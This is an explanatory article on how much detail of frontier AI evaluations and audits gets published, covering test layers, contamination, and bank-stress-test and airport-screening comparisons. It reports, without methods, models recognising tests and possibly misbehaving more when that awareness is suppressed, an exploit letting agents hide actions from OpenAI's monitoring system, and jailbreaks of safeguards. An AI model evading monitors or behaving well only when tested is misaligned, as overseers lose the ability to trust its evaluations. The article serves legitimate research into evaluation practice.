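# Disclosure and secrecy of security-sensitive details in frontier AI evaluations and audits

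## Which details of an AI evaluation are in dispute, and who wants to see them?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers, governments and outside specialists test these models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or coaching someone through making a weapon, often before public release. An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. An *audit* is an independent check of a developer's safety and security claims that draws on non-public information. It may include evaluations, but auditors may also read internal records and interview staff. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors should examine the whole company, including how it protects its models from theft.

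There is open disagreement about how much detail of an AI evaluation to publish. Publishing everything could help an attacker, expose a weakness that nobody has repaired yet, or spoil the test for the next model, but if nothing is published, everyone outside the testing team has to take the result on trust. In the United States, the dispute centres on the voluntary testing framework that the White House finalised in August 2026 under Executive Order 14409. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that officials had disclosed neither the document nor the testing metrics.

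### Who tests the models

Developers test their own models first and publish selected results in a report that accompanies the release, usually called a "system card" or "model card". They know the model best, but they also have a product to sell, and Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to distrust a company that evaluates itself.

Some governments have built their own testing teams. The United Kingdom has the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. By May 2026 it had completed more than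 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give the centre model versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so its staff can learn things about a model that ordinary customers cannot. Neither institute has regulatory powers, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

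Private evaluators do similar work. In November 2026, four of them (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) agreed to assess OpenAI's internal models, on terms that Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticised as too narrow. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* lists three jobs the company gives outsiders: running independent evaluations, reviewing the methods behind the company's own evaluations, and probing a model directly as subject experts. A methods reviewer has to see how the company built its test and interpreted the results, while an expert prober can do much of the job with access to the model alone. All of this work depends on the companies' willingness to take part, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

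### The layers of a test

A headline finding such as "the model does not meaningfully help beginners" rests on at least eight kinds of detail: the threat, the threshold, the type of task, the test items with their answer key, the elicitation method, the scoring rule, the results, and the weaknesses found. Someone can publish some of these and withhold others. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) includes most of them, under various names, in its reporting checklist for chemical and biological tests.

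A laboratory trial makes the layers easier to tell apart. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

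The *threat* is the path to harm that the test is meant to represent: who acts, with what skill, and towards what end. Here it was a beginner who teaches himself the practical skills needed to produce a virus. This layer shows what the result covers and where it stops applying, since a finding about beginners is weak evidence about trained biologists. A threat can be stated harmlessly in one sentence, but testing teams work from a more detailed version. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* notes that detailed risk modelling often requires highly sensitive information about particular routes to harm and the people who might take them.

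The *threshold* is the result at which people treat a model as dangerous enough to trigger a review, a safeguard or a legal duty. Without it, a reader can't tell whether a result should change anyone's behaviour. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a worrying ability, and UK AISI aims to fix such results in advance. Hong and colleagues fixed the main outcome of their laboratory trial before it began, but the trial had no danger threshold. They observe that the field has not agreed on how much help to a novice counts as meaningful.

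The next detail is the *type of task*, which helps readers judge how far the test is from real harm. UK AISI uses written question sets, longer tasks that a model does with software tools (often finding a "flag" hidden in a target computer system), open-ended probing by experts, and comparisons of people working with and without AI. Results can depend on the type of task. Frontier models had already beaten experts on written biology tests when Hong's team started its trial, which it ran because nobody knew whether those scores carried over to hands-on work.

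A *test item* is a single question, task or scenario together with its answer key. Outsiders who have the items can judge the quality of the questions and rerun them, but anyone who has them can also train a model to pass the test. In some fields the answer key is hazardous because it contains correct answers about weapons or attacks. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guidance post on the website of Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), advises evaluators to describe how they built and checked such a dataset without releasing its contents. The trial's designers avoided the problem by setting five laboratory exercises with low-risk materials, giving participants only goals and leaving them to find the methods.

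*Elicitation* is the prompting, tools and training that testers use to draw out a model's full ability. Readers need to know how it was done to judge whether a low score reflects a weak model or inadequate testing. UK AISI tries different prompts, gives models extra training and software tools, and breaks through their safeguards, but says it still has a long way to go before it could claim to reach what a determined user might achieve. In the laboratory trial, the models ran without their safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous exchanges), and every participant had four hours of general training in using AI. Even so, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Elicitation details are awkward to publish because a description of a broken safeguard that lets other testers repeat the work would also let attackers copy it.

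The *scoring rule* defines what counts as success. UK AISI scores answers with human experts or with a second AI model that applies an expert's rubric and is calibrated against human scores. In the trial, the staff who scored the samples did not know which group had produced them. The team lowered the pass mark for one exercise after the study had ended, but before anyone had learned who was in which group. It explained that the original mark did not suit the small quantities of material that participants received. If the scoring rule had been kept secret, readers would not have known about the change and could not have judged the reason for it.

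In the *results*, 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core exercises, against 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). These rates alone don't show how uncertain the findings are. The team had planned for much higher completion rates, roughly 40 and 19 per cent, so the trial had little power to detect a moderate effect. A later analysis that pooled all five exercises put the likely benefit of AI at about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues warn against reading the trial as a worst case, or as an estimate for users with better tools. Results from simpler tests are uncertain too. In ISED's example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly would be expected to score from 74 to 89 per cent on similar questions.

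The last kind of detail is the *weaknesses found*, the particular faults in a model or its safeguards. The developer can use these to make repairs, and an attacker can exploit them. The faults found in the trial were mild (the models often recommended the wrong reagents for one exercise), but a security review turns up more serious ones. In the summer of 2026, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, examined OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions, as The Straits Times reported in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the patches.

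The laboratory team published nearly every layer of its trial, down to the analysis code, after an advisory board with experts in biosecurity, virology and national security had weighed the risks and authorised publication. Two of the trial's funders, one of them an association of AI companies, each had a seat on that board. The team could publish this much because the trial used harmless exercises. A test built on real attack methods could not be published as fully, and the argument over such tests is mostly about test items, elicitation and unrepaired weaknesses. A threshold, whether a number or a category, seldom reveals a technique to an attacker, yet the testing metrics are among the details the White House has withheld.

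### The readers

Developers want to know about weaknesses in enough detail to fix them. After the monitoring review, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which the company could remove sensitive passages. A developer has a weaker case for seeing the test items, because it could train its next model on them. The AI Security Institute therefore asks companies to guarantee that they will not log its test sessions, and it wants them to trust its results without seeing its full method.

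Outside auditors need the method, the company's internal results and an account of its safeguards to check whether the company's claims are true. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that fuller access lowers the chance of missing a real danger or raising a false alarm. A regulator has to decide whether a developer has met a legal duty, so it needs thresholds, results and enough of the method to judge how reliable the results are. Brundage and colleagues would send the complete audit report to company boards and executives and, in some cases, to regulators, and give everyone else a summary or a redacted version.

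A court may have to decide whether a company knew about a fault before someone was harmed, and a summary written for the public is poor evidence of that. The opposing party wants the same records as the judge in order to contest them, so disclosure to a court usually means disclosure to an adversary too. Legislators ask more broadly whether the agency they fund is doing its job and whether the law needs to change. In August 2026 Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

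Rival developers can use the details legitimately, to check their own models for a weakness that a tester found elsewhere, but they can also use them to learn how a competitor builds its products. AI companies worry that evaluators working on their premises could take proprietary information to rivals, and Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator who serves several companies might pass on know-how unintentionally.

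"The public" covers customers, investors, insurers, journalists and independent scientists. Most of them need to know the threat, the result and some reason to believe the result. Scientists want enough detail about the method to repeat the test. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project brought a freedom-of-information lawsuit over the US testing framework, and the administration then declined to hand over key documents despite a September agreement.

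Future AI models are readers in a loose sense, because developers train them on text from the internet. A published test item can end up in the next model's training data, and that model may then score well because its training data included the answers. Researchers call this contamination. ISED concludes that evaluators can reduce it substantially only by holding back a large share of their items, because a developer can also use the released ones to generate similar training material.

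### Four grounds for saying no

Officials and companies often call a detail "sensitive" when they refuse to release it. The word can stand for four grounds for refusing, and a reader who wants the detail must overcome each one differently.

Under *classification*, government officials formally mark information as harmful to national security if released, and only people with a security clearance and a need to know may see it. *Legal privilege* lets a party withhold certain material, such as advice from its lawyers, even in a court case. A *trade secret* is commercially valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A judge can still order its disclosure in a lawsuit, usually with conditions on who may read it. The fourth ground is the *tester's own discretion* to withhold a detail when it judges that releasing it would do more harm than good. This requires no statute,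 and the tester can reverse the decision at any time.

There can be several grounds for withholding parts of a single test report. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the American centre the task of leading "unclassified evaluations", though its agreements with developers also support testing in classified environments. An unclassified report could still contain a developer's trade secrets, as well as test items that the centre's staff would rather keep for the next model. Contracts can make the grounds harder to tell apart. Under the terms that Apollo Research announced, as quoted by Mother Jones, OpenAI may withhold information because of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection". An auditor who met a refusal would have to ask which of these applied before proposing a way around it.

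## What harm can publishing a test do?

Officials, companies and researchers have suggested five ways that publishing details of a test could do harm. The test may teach readers the dangerous knowledge it covers, leak into training data, help models recognize when they are being tested, reveal to adversaries what a government knows, or point attackers to unrepaired faults. The evidence is strongest for leakage into training data, and none of the five applies to every part of a test.

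### Teaching the hazard

A dataset of several hundred questions about making a weapon, with answers checked by specialists, could serve as a manual for a beginner. ISED would let only vetted people with a legitimate need see such a dataset. Transcripts carry a similar risk because the record of a successful test includes the model's answer, even if the question reveals nothing dangerous.

The clearest examples come from biology. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, built the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in lab work with viruses. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) lists it among private tests of "dual-use" abilities, meaning those useful for both medicine and weapons. The July 2026 version has 279 questions and, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Keeping it private therefore needs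 another justification, perhaps the combined value of a lot of good troubleshooting advice or the risk of contamination.

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a newer SecureBio test, measures whether models refuse dangerous requests. Fifteen specialists wrote its 542 prompts, and a model should refuse 398 of them for ordinary users and answer the other 144. Organisations with a track record in AI safety research can request the prompts, but the public cannot download them. The prompts have no answer key, so they teach less, though a reader can still learn from a well-chosen question which step matters. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tests whether AI agents notice a biological hazard concealed in a research task. It was released with two public examples, and access to the full set of 107 is restricted.

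*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) describes a test built around protein toxins. Its scoring code runs each model-generated sequence through a series of filters, and someone could use the results to pick out promising candidates. The researchers published the code anyway, arguing that people can already exploit the gap in current safeguards with public tools, while defenders have nothing comparable. But they review every request for the prompts, and they published no generated sequence that passed the filters.

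BioTIER's results support a broader version of that objection. DeepSeek-V3.1, the most permissive of the 52 models that Marshall and colleagues tested, answered 379 of the 398 prompts that it should have refused. Anyone who can think of the questions can get some sort of answer to nearly all of them. The team scored only whether a model gave the substance requested, not whether its answers were correct. Answer keys in particular are worth guarding, because a beginner using a permissive model has no way to tell which answers are correct without something like an expert-checked key. This argument gives no reason to hide a score or a threshold.

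### Contamination and gaming

The best-documented case of a test whose scores lost their meaning is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from open-source Python projects. The model receives a real bug report and the unrepaired code, and has to write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI released this version in August 2024, and developers soon quoted scores on it with every major model. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting its own scores and urged others to stop too, giving its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

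OpenAI had audited 138 problems that its older model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found that 59.4 per cent had serious faults, mostly hidden tests that rejected correct fixes for lacking a detail the bug report never mentioned.

The company then looked for signs that models had been trained on the problems. It gave GPT-5 the full details of each task and up to 15 turns to get matching details from three other models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview). All three reproduced the original human fix, or exact details of the problem text, for at least some tasks. In one case, Gemini did this when given only the task's identification number.

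The two faults make each other worse. If a hidden test accepts only the original fix, a model that remembers that fix will pass where a better programmer fails. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its written reasoning included a parameter that was in the software's release notes but not in the bug report. OpenAI did not estimate how many points of a typical score came from memory. For a sense of scale, *SHELF* (2026) cites GSM1k, a mathematics test that researchers built to match an older one. Accuracy was up to eight points lower on GSM1k than on the older test.

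SWE-bench Verified is weaker evidence for secrecy than it first appears. The bugs and their fixes were on public websites before anybody turned them into a test, so hiding the test file would not have kept them out of training data. The audit supports writing new items and keeping those private, as OpenAI recommends. Writing items privately is expensive, and in the meantime OpenAI switched to the public part of another test, SWE-bench Pro. It later estimated in *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* that about 30 per cent of the tasks there were broken too.

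Keeping test items from the public also doesn't help if the developer has them. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation. Almost all of the problems are private. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists 10 public problems among the main 300 and 2 among the 50 hardest. OpenAI's o3 set a record on FrontierMath, and in January 2025 a dispute broke out over who had paid for the test.

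Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirmed that OpenAI had commissioned and owned the 300 problems. OpenAI could read both the problems and the solutions, except for a set of 50, still in preparation, for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch could not show the problems or solutions to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. Epoch had also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement.

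Most of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had believed that only Epoch would use their work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The headline of Meyer (2025), *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, indicates how harsh the critics were. Epoch replied in the discussion under *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems.

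Nothing in Epoch's account suggests that OpenAI broke the agreement. But a developer can gain from a test without training on it, for instance by choosing the version of a model that scores best. Rivals and critics could not check for this, because the items were kept secret from them but not from OpenAI, which had the most to gain. If items are withheld to prevent contamination, they should be withheld first from the developer whose model is being tested. SecureBio shares BioTIER with developers, so Marshall and colleagues hold back a separate set of prompts to detect leakage.

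### Models that notice the test

Some models can tell a test from ordinary use, an ability researchers call *evaluation awareness*. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, the result doesn't show how it behaves in ordinary use. The argument for secrecy is that published papers, transcripts and test items end up in training data, where future models can learn what tests look like.

Several developers and testers have seen models say that they might be in a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) report in *EvalDetectBench* that Apollo Research found Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoning about evaluations in up to a third of its runs in tests for scheming (covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend). Anthropic found that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced such suspicions rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training.

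Because models may also recognise a test without saying so, Li and colleagues, two of whom work at UK AISI, asked 12 models directly about 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. For each model, they chose up to five questions that best drew out its judgement, such as whether a conversation arose from a genuine need. They scored the answers by AUROC, which here is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each closed model family, the newest model scored highest.

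These figures are roughly an upper limit on what models do unprompted. A model that can sort the transcripts when asked may not do so unprompted, though one that cannot is unlikely to. The real conversations came from public collections that may not resemble any company's traffic. Which model had written a transcript should not have affected the judgements, but it explained about 11 per cent of the variation in them.

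*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examines the internal activity of six open-weight models. For each model, a simple statistical probe of that activity separated test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.7. But a second AI that read the models' responses found no sign of awareness of being tested in at least 93.9 per cent of each model's responses. A tester who relies on the written reasoning could therefore miss much of this awareness.

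The team could examine every stage of training for the two Olmo models, and in both the distinction was present before the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. This is consistent with models learning the distinction from internet text, but does not prove it, because a school mathematics problem looks different from a chat message whether or not a model has seen that problem before.

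Whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is less settled. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to suppress its remarks about being tested. In some cases, the model became more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 finding by Knecht and colleagues that models which say they are being tested behave much the same anyway. The concern has already affected at least one evaluation. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model said it suspected a test so often that the evaluator considered its tests unreliable.

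Secrecy probably helps less when models recognise tests than it does with contamination. If a model recognises a test because the scenario is artificial, the remedy is a more realistic test, since hiding the items leaves the scenario just as artificial. Publication could still make the problem worse. Li and colleagues released their collection of transcripts, sorted into tests and real use, and a developer could train a model on it to tell the two apart. But the release also gives every tester a way to measure the problem, and the team wants awareness scores reported alongside safety results as standard practice.

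### Showing a government's hand

A government that published its cyber tests would reveal to other governments which attacks it worries about, which it can detect and, by what the tests leave out, which it has not thought of. A Semafor commentary on the White House framework makes the related argument that seeing new models early gives the United States a head start that could help with both attack and defence in cyberspace, and that a government would want to keep this private.

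This argument has the least public evidence behind it, partly because a convincing demonstration would have to reveal the secret. Outsiders can still check how far it applies, because governments already publish some of what they fear. The United States lists the dangerous pathogens and toxins that it regulates as "select agents", and BioTIER labels its prompts by that list and by the Australia Group's list of regulated agents. An adversary learns nothing from hearing that a government tests models on pathogens from a published list, but might learn a lot from hearing which step the government thinks an amateur would fail at.

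The same Semafor commentary points out that nobody approves medicines or cars by secret tests, and suspects that the US government has little to hide so far. The comparison is a bit unfair to the government, because a foreign army gains nothing from knowing how a regulator crash-tests cars. But it does show that sensitivity is a weak argument for withholding everything. The fact that a cyber test contains sensitive scenarios doesn't explain why the public cannot know how many there were, who reviewed them, or what result would have counted as alarming.

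### Unrepaired weaknesses

Attackers could copy a fully described attack on a model's safeguards, but testers can usually report the weakness without the method. For example, the UK AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) reports, without giving the prompts, that users broke some models' safeguards immediately with basic prompting and that more sophisticated techniques took a couple of hours.

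In a more recent example, Marshall and colleagues found in BioTIER that a single theme accounted for 42 to 45 per cent of the dangerous prompts that the four best-performing models answered but should not have. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on that theme. The paper calls the theme only "CA-1", so readers learn that the weakness exists and roughly how large it is, but not which topic it involves.

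Withholding details of a weakness also protects a developer who never fixes it, and the reason for withholding them often disappears quickly. When SecureBio tested four of the models again in July 2026, weeks after the first round, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the dangerous prompts had risen from 45.5 to 73.5 per cent, while GPT-5.5's and Grok 4.20's had fallen by 15 and 12 points. A detailed finding about a model that its developer can update may be harmless after a few months, though the two falls suggest it could become dangerous again a few months later. Models that anyone can download are different, because the developer cannot fix the copies already in circulation.

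Developers also want to hide how their defences work, but they have less to protect than they may think, because outsiders can infer some of this from ordinary access. Marshall and colleagues could tell that a filter around the model produced almost all of Gemini's refusals in July and none in May.

### Would a sound test survive publication?

The standard reply to arguments like these comes from computer security. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a nineteenth-century cryptographer, held that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Engineers who rely on hiding a design ("security through obscurity") lose their protection when it leaks, and until then outsiders can't point out their mistakes. By the same reasoning, a good AI test should remain useful after its designers publish how it works.

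The UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) began from the opposite position, explaining in February 2024 that it kept the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. It did not elaborate, but the obvious risk is that a developer tunes its model to the test. UK AISI has since been more selective, releasing its testing software but withholding much of what it runs on it. It released the software, Inspect, in May 2024 (*AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform*). SecureBio used Inspect for BioTIER, and the EvalDetectBench software works with any test built for Inspect. UK AISI still keeps its full method from the companies it tests.

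Kerckhoffs's rule is compatible with that division, because his cipher also has a secret part, the key. In an AI test, the items and answer key correspond to the cipher's key, while the threat, threshold, scoring rule and general procedure belong to the design. Suppose a government announces that a model scoring 60 per cent on a private set of questions will trigger extra safeguards. A developer that wanted its model to score 59 couldn't aim that precisely without the questions or close imitations of them. It would have to make the model worse at the whole subject, which the government would probably welcome, or train it to hide its ability, which good elicitation should uncover. Publishing the threshold therefore does little to help a developer game the test, as long as the items stay private.

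The analogy fails because test questions are much harder to replace than cipher keys. An engineer can replace a key in a second, but BioTIER's prompts required 15 specialists and three rounds of expert review. Leaking the answers to a test of weapons knowledge is worse, because they remain dangerous even if the questions are replaced. A tester can publish some details of elicitation, such as how many attempts it made and which tools it gave the model, but publishing a working attack on a safeguard exposes somebody else's system. Publication can also make some test procedures less effective. If a tester describes in detail how it disguised a test as customer traffic, later models may train on the description and learn to recognize the disguise.

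## What is lost when a test stays secret?

Epoch AI kept almost all of FrontierMath private, which also shut out most of the mathematicians who could have spotted its mistakes. An AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. A month later, Epoch put the share with errors at 42 per cent. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, out of an original 350. Earlier human reviews had flagged only about one problem in 20, according to *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a blog post by the marketing company Digital Applied.

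According to the same post, the leading model gained roughly ten points on the hardest problems after the correction, and the ranking of models stayed largely the same. Scores rise when a tester fixes a faulty answer key because the old key marked some correct answers wrong. This matters little in a mathematics contest, but in a test of weapons knowledge the same fault would make a dangerous model look safer than it is and could keep it below the threshold for extra safeguards.

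Open tests have errors too. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of expert-level questions that anyone can read. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, had specialists check the exam's written chemistry and biology questions. Published research directly contradicted about 29 per cent of the answers, according to *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*. SWE-bench Verified was public for a year and a half before OpenAI reported how many of its problems were broken. Secrecy probably let FrontierMath's errors last longer, but nobody has measured by how much. The clearer difference is that FutureHouse could check the exam without its makers' permission.

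### Results that outsiders cannot repeat

Epoch publishes its prompt, its code and the limits it sets on each attempt, so an outsider can copy the procedure. But only 12 of the 338 remaining problems are public. A model that solved nine of those 12 might have a true success rate between about 47 and 91 per cent, a range too wide to confirm or refute most published scores. Government tests can be even harder to repeat, now that CAISI has stopped publishing its reports.

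### Findings that nobody publishes

In October 2024, about 40 AI researchers spent two days attacking several AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. NIST ran the exercise with Humane Intelligence, an AI safety organisation. The targets included Meta's Llama model and Synthesia's software for making video avatars. Representatives of the companies attended. WIRED revealed in August 2025 that the resulting report had never been published.

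The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* summarises WIRED's story. The teams found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. For instance, Llama gave information about joining terrorist groups when asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. The teams also found that some categories in NIST's own risk framework for generative AI were too vague to use.

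Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials had held the report back to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said similar work had also been very difficult to publish under President Biden. One participant, writing in *unofficial publication* (2025), confirms that the report never appeared and invites readers to draw their own conclusions from the date, January 2025.

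The evidence about motive is thin, because it comes from anonymous sources and the agencies declined to comment. Security concerns could have justified withholding the working attacks, at least until the companies had fixed their products, but not the faults in NIST's framework, which were no use to an attacker and would have helped anyone planning a similar test. In July 2025 the administration itself called for more exercises of this kind in its AI action plan.

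### Rules that firms cannot read

A government that keeps its thresholds secret can treat two similar models differently without anyone noticing. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that critics of the White House framework worry officials may be quietly deciding which companies get a head start. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill to give the job to a civilian agency, wants the public to be able to see and question the rules. Neither shows that officials have favoured anyone, but outsiders could hardly prove favouritism without seeing the rules.

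A secret rule can be unfair to the firms it governs even if officials apply it evenly. Under the American legal principle of *fair notice*, the government may not punish someone for breaking a rule that they had no reasonable way of knowing. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court threw out the broadcasting regulator's indecency findings against two networks because the regulator had not warned them that brief swearing or nudity would count as indecent.

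The White House framework is voluntary, so a developer would struggle to make this argument in court. But if Thierer is right that the framework works like a licence, and a company cannot in practice release a model without a favourable review, then the company needs to know the standard as much as one facing a fine does. Other American regulators have dealt with this problem, and with the other drawbacks of secrecy, for decades.

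### Airport screening

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) can label unclassified material "sensitive security information" if it judges that release would harm transport security. Its regulations cover tests of airport screeners and the screeners' scores. Airlines, airports and others with a need to know may read the material without a full security clearance, but they may not pass it on. Congress has forbidden the agency to use the label to hide mistakes or inefficiency, or to spare anyone embarrassment.

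In 2015, undercover staff from the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general tried to carry mock explosives and banned weapons through airport checkpoints. On 1 June, ABC News reported that they had succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts. The department reassigned the TSA's acting head the same day. It also announced retraining for screeners and new tests of the equipment, though it said it had begun these changes before the leak.

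The inspector general, John Roth, published a short summary that September, without a failure rate, and kept the full report secret. He told a House committee in November that his staff had tested eight airports with consistent results, and that equipment, procedures and people had all failed. An attacker could not have learned how to hide a weapon from any of this or from the leaked failure rate of 96 per cent, although so high a rate might have encouraged someone to try. The inspector general's office repeated the tests in 2017 and again gave no failure rate, but ABC News again reported one, of around 80 per cent. The public therefore had to rely on leaks to learn whether screening had improved.

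Roth had already accused the TSA of misusing the label. In January 2015 he published an audit of computer security at New York's John F. Kennedy airport with passages blacked out at the agency's insistence. He protested that earlier audits had included similar details, and said he feared officials were hiding criticism. Staff of the House oversight committee had reached a similar conclusion in a 2014 report, and added that the TSA had released some material against the advice of its own specialists. Congress's ban on using the label to hide embarrassment was hard to enforce because the TSA itself decided what to label.

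The inspector general had a legal right to inspect the agency and report to Congress, whereas private AI evaluators get access by agreement with the company they are testing. He could also publish a failure rate and still repeat the test easily by hiding the next mock weapon somewhere else, but replacing AI test questions takes much longer.

### Bank stress tests

Every year the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, tests whether large banks could keep lending through a severe recession. It writes a hypothetical recession scenario and runs each bank's data through 21 component models to project the bank's capital (roughly, its cushion against losses) over nine quarters. For years the Fed published the scenario beforehand and each bank's results afterwards, but kept the details of the models secret. From 2019 it also listed the main variables in each model, according to the Federal Reserve's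 *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025).

Since 2020 the results have helped determine how much capital each bank must hold. The Fed takes the bank's starting capital ratio, subtracts the lowest ratio in the simulated recession, and adds a year of planned dividends. A bank that starts at 13 per cent, falls to 10 and plans dividends worth 0.5 per cent would need a buffer of 3.5 per cent. The percentages are of "risk-weighted" assets, which count riskier loans more heavily. For a bank with $1 trillion of these assets, a change of half a percentage point in the Fed's projection changes the capital it must hold by $5 billion, and the bank could not see the equation used to make that projection.

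The Fed kept its models secret mainly to prevent gaming. A bank that knew the equations could move its money into assets whose risks the models underestimated, and pass the test without becoming any safer. If every bank copied the Fed's models, they would also miss the same risks the Fed missed, a situation Fed staff call a "model monoculture".

On 23 December 2024 the Fed announced that it would propose making its stress-test models more transparent, and banking and business groups sued it the next day. They argued that the Fed had "adopted in secret" models that produced unexplained swings in capital requirements, Banking Dive reported. The groups accepted that the coming changes might satisfy them, but they filed before a January deadline to keep their right to sue, according to Bloomberg Government's *Banks Sue Fed in Challenge to How Stress Tests Are Conducted*. The two sides then had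 the case paused and were asking for a further pause in October 2025, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Plaintiffs, Fed seek extension of court stay in stress test lawsuit* (2025), so the suit put pressure on the Fed but did not produce a ruling on whether the secrecy was lawful.

That same month the Fed proposed to publish every model's equations, variables, coefficients (the numbers that set how much each variable counts) and known limitations, and the alternatives staff had considered. Each year it would invite comments on the imaginary recession and on any material change to the models. *Fed opens stress tests to public comment* (regreport.info, 2025) quotes Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, making the fair-notice argument: "Regulated firms should be subject to clearly articulated and transparent rules." She also acknowledged that the Fed had promised the changes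 to avoid litigation.

In the memo *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability*, Fed staff expected outside comments to improve the models and investors to judge banks better (Aiken, Williams and colleagues, 2025). But they also warned that consultation could delay an important change while banks took on risks that the test underrated. A change would count as material if it moved any bank's projected capital ratio by 0.2 percentage points, or the average by 0.1, so the most important corrections would have to wait. Governor Michael Barr objected that banks would game the test and make their balance sheets look better for it, and that the models would stop developing (Hintze, 2026).

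Opening the stress test drew few reviewers at first. The hypothetical recession proposed for 2026 received only five comments, according to the Federal Reserve's *Review of Comments*. In February 2026 the Fed still kept existing capital buffers in place until 2027, so that it could revise its models in response to public feedback before using them to set new buffers (Federal Reserve, 2026).

Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the Fed's board approved the final stress test rules by six votes to one on 30 September 2026. TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade* reports that the Fed expects year-to-year swings in capital requirements to fall by about half. Publication would not account for all of that reduction, because from 2028 the Fed will also average each bank's last two results.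 Banks with large trading operations will face two hypothetical market crashes each year, and the Fed will count whichever causes the larger loss. This should make it harder for a bank to arrange its portfolio around one of them.

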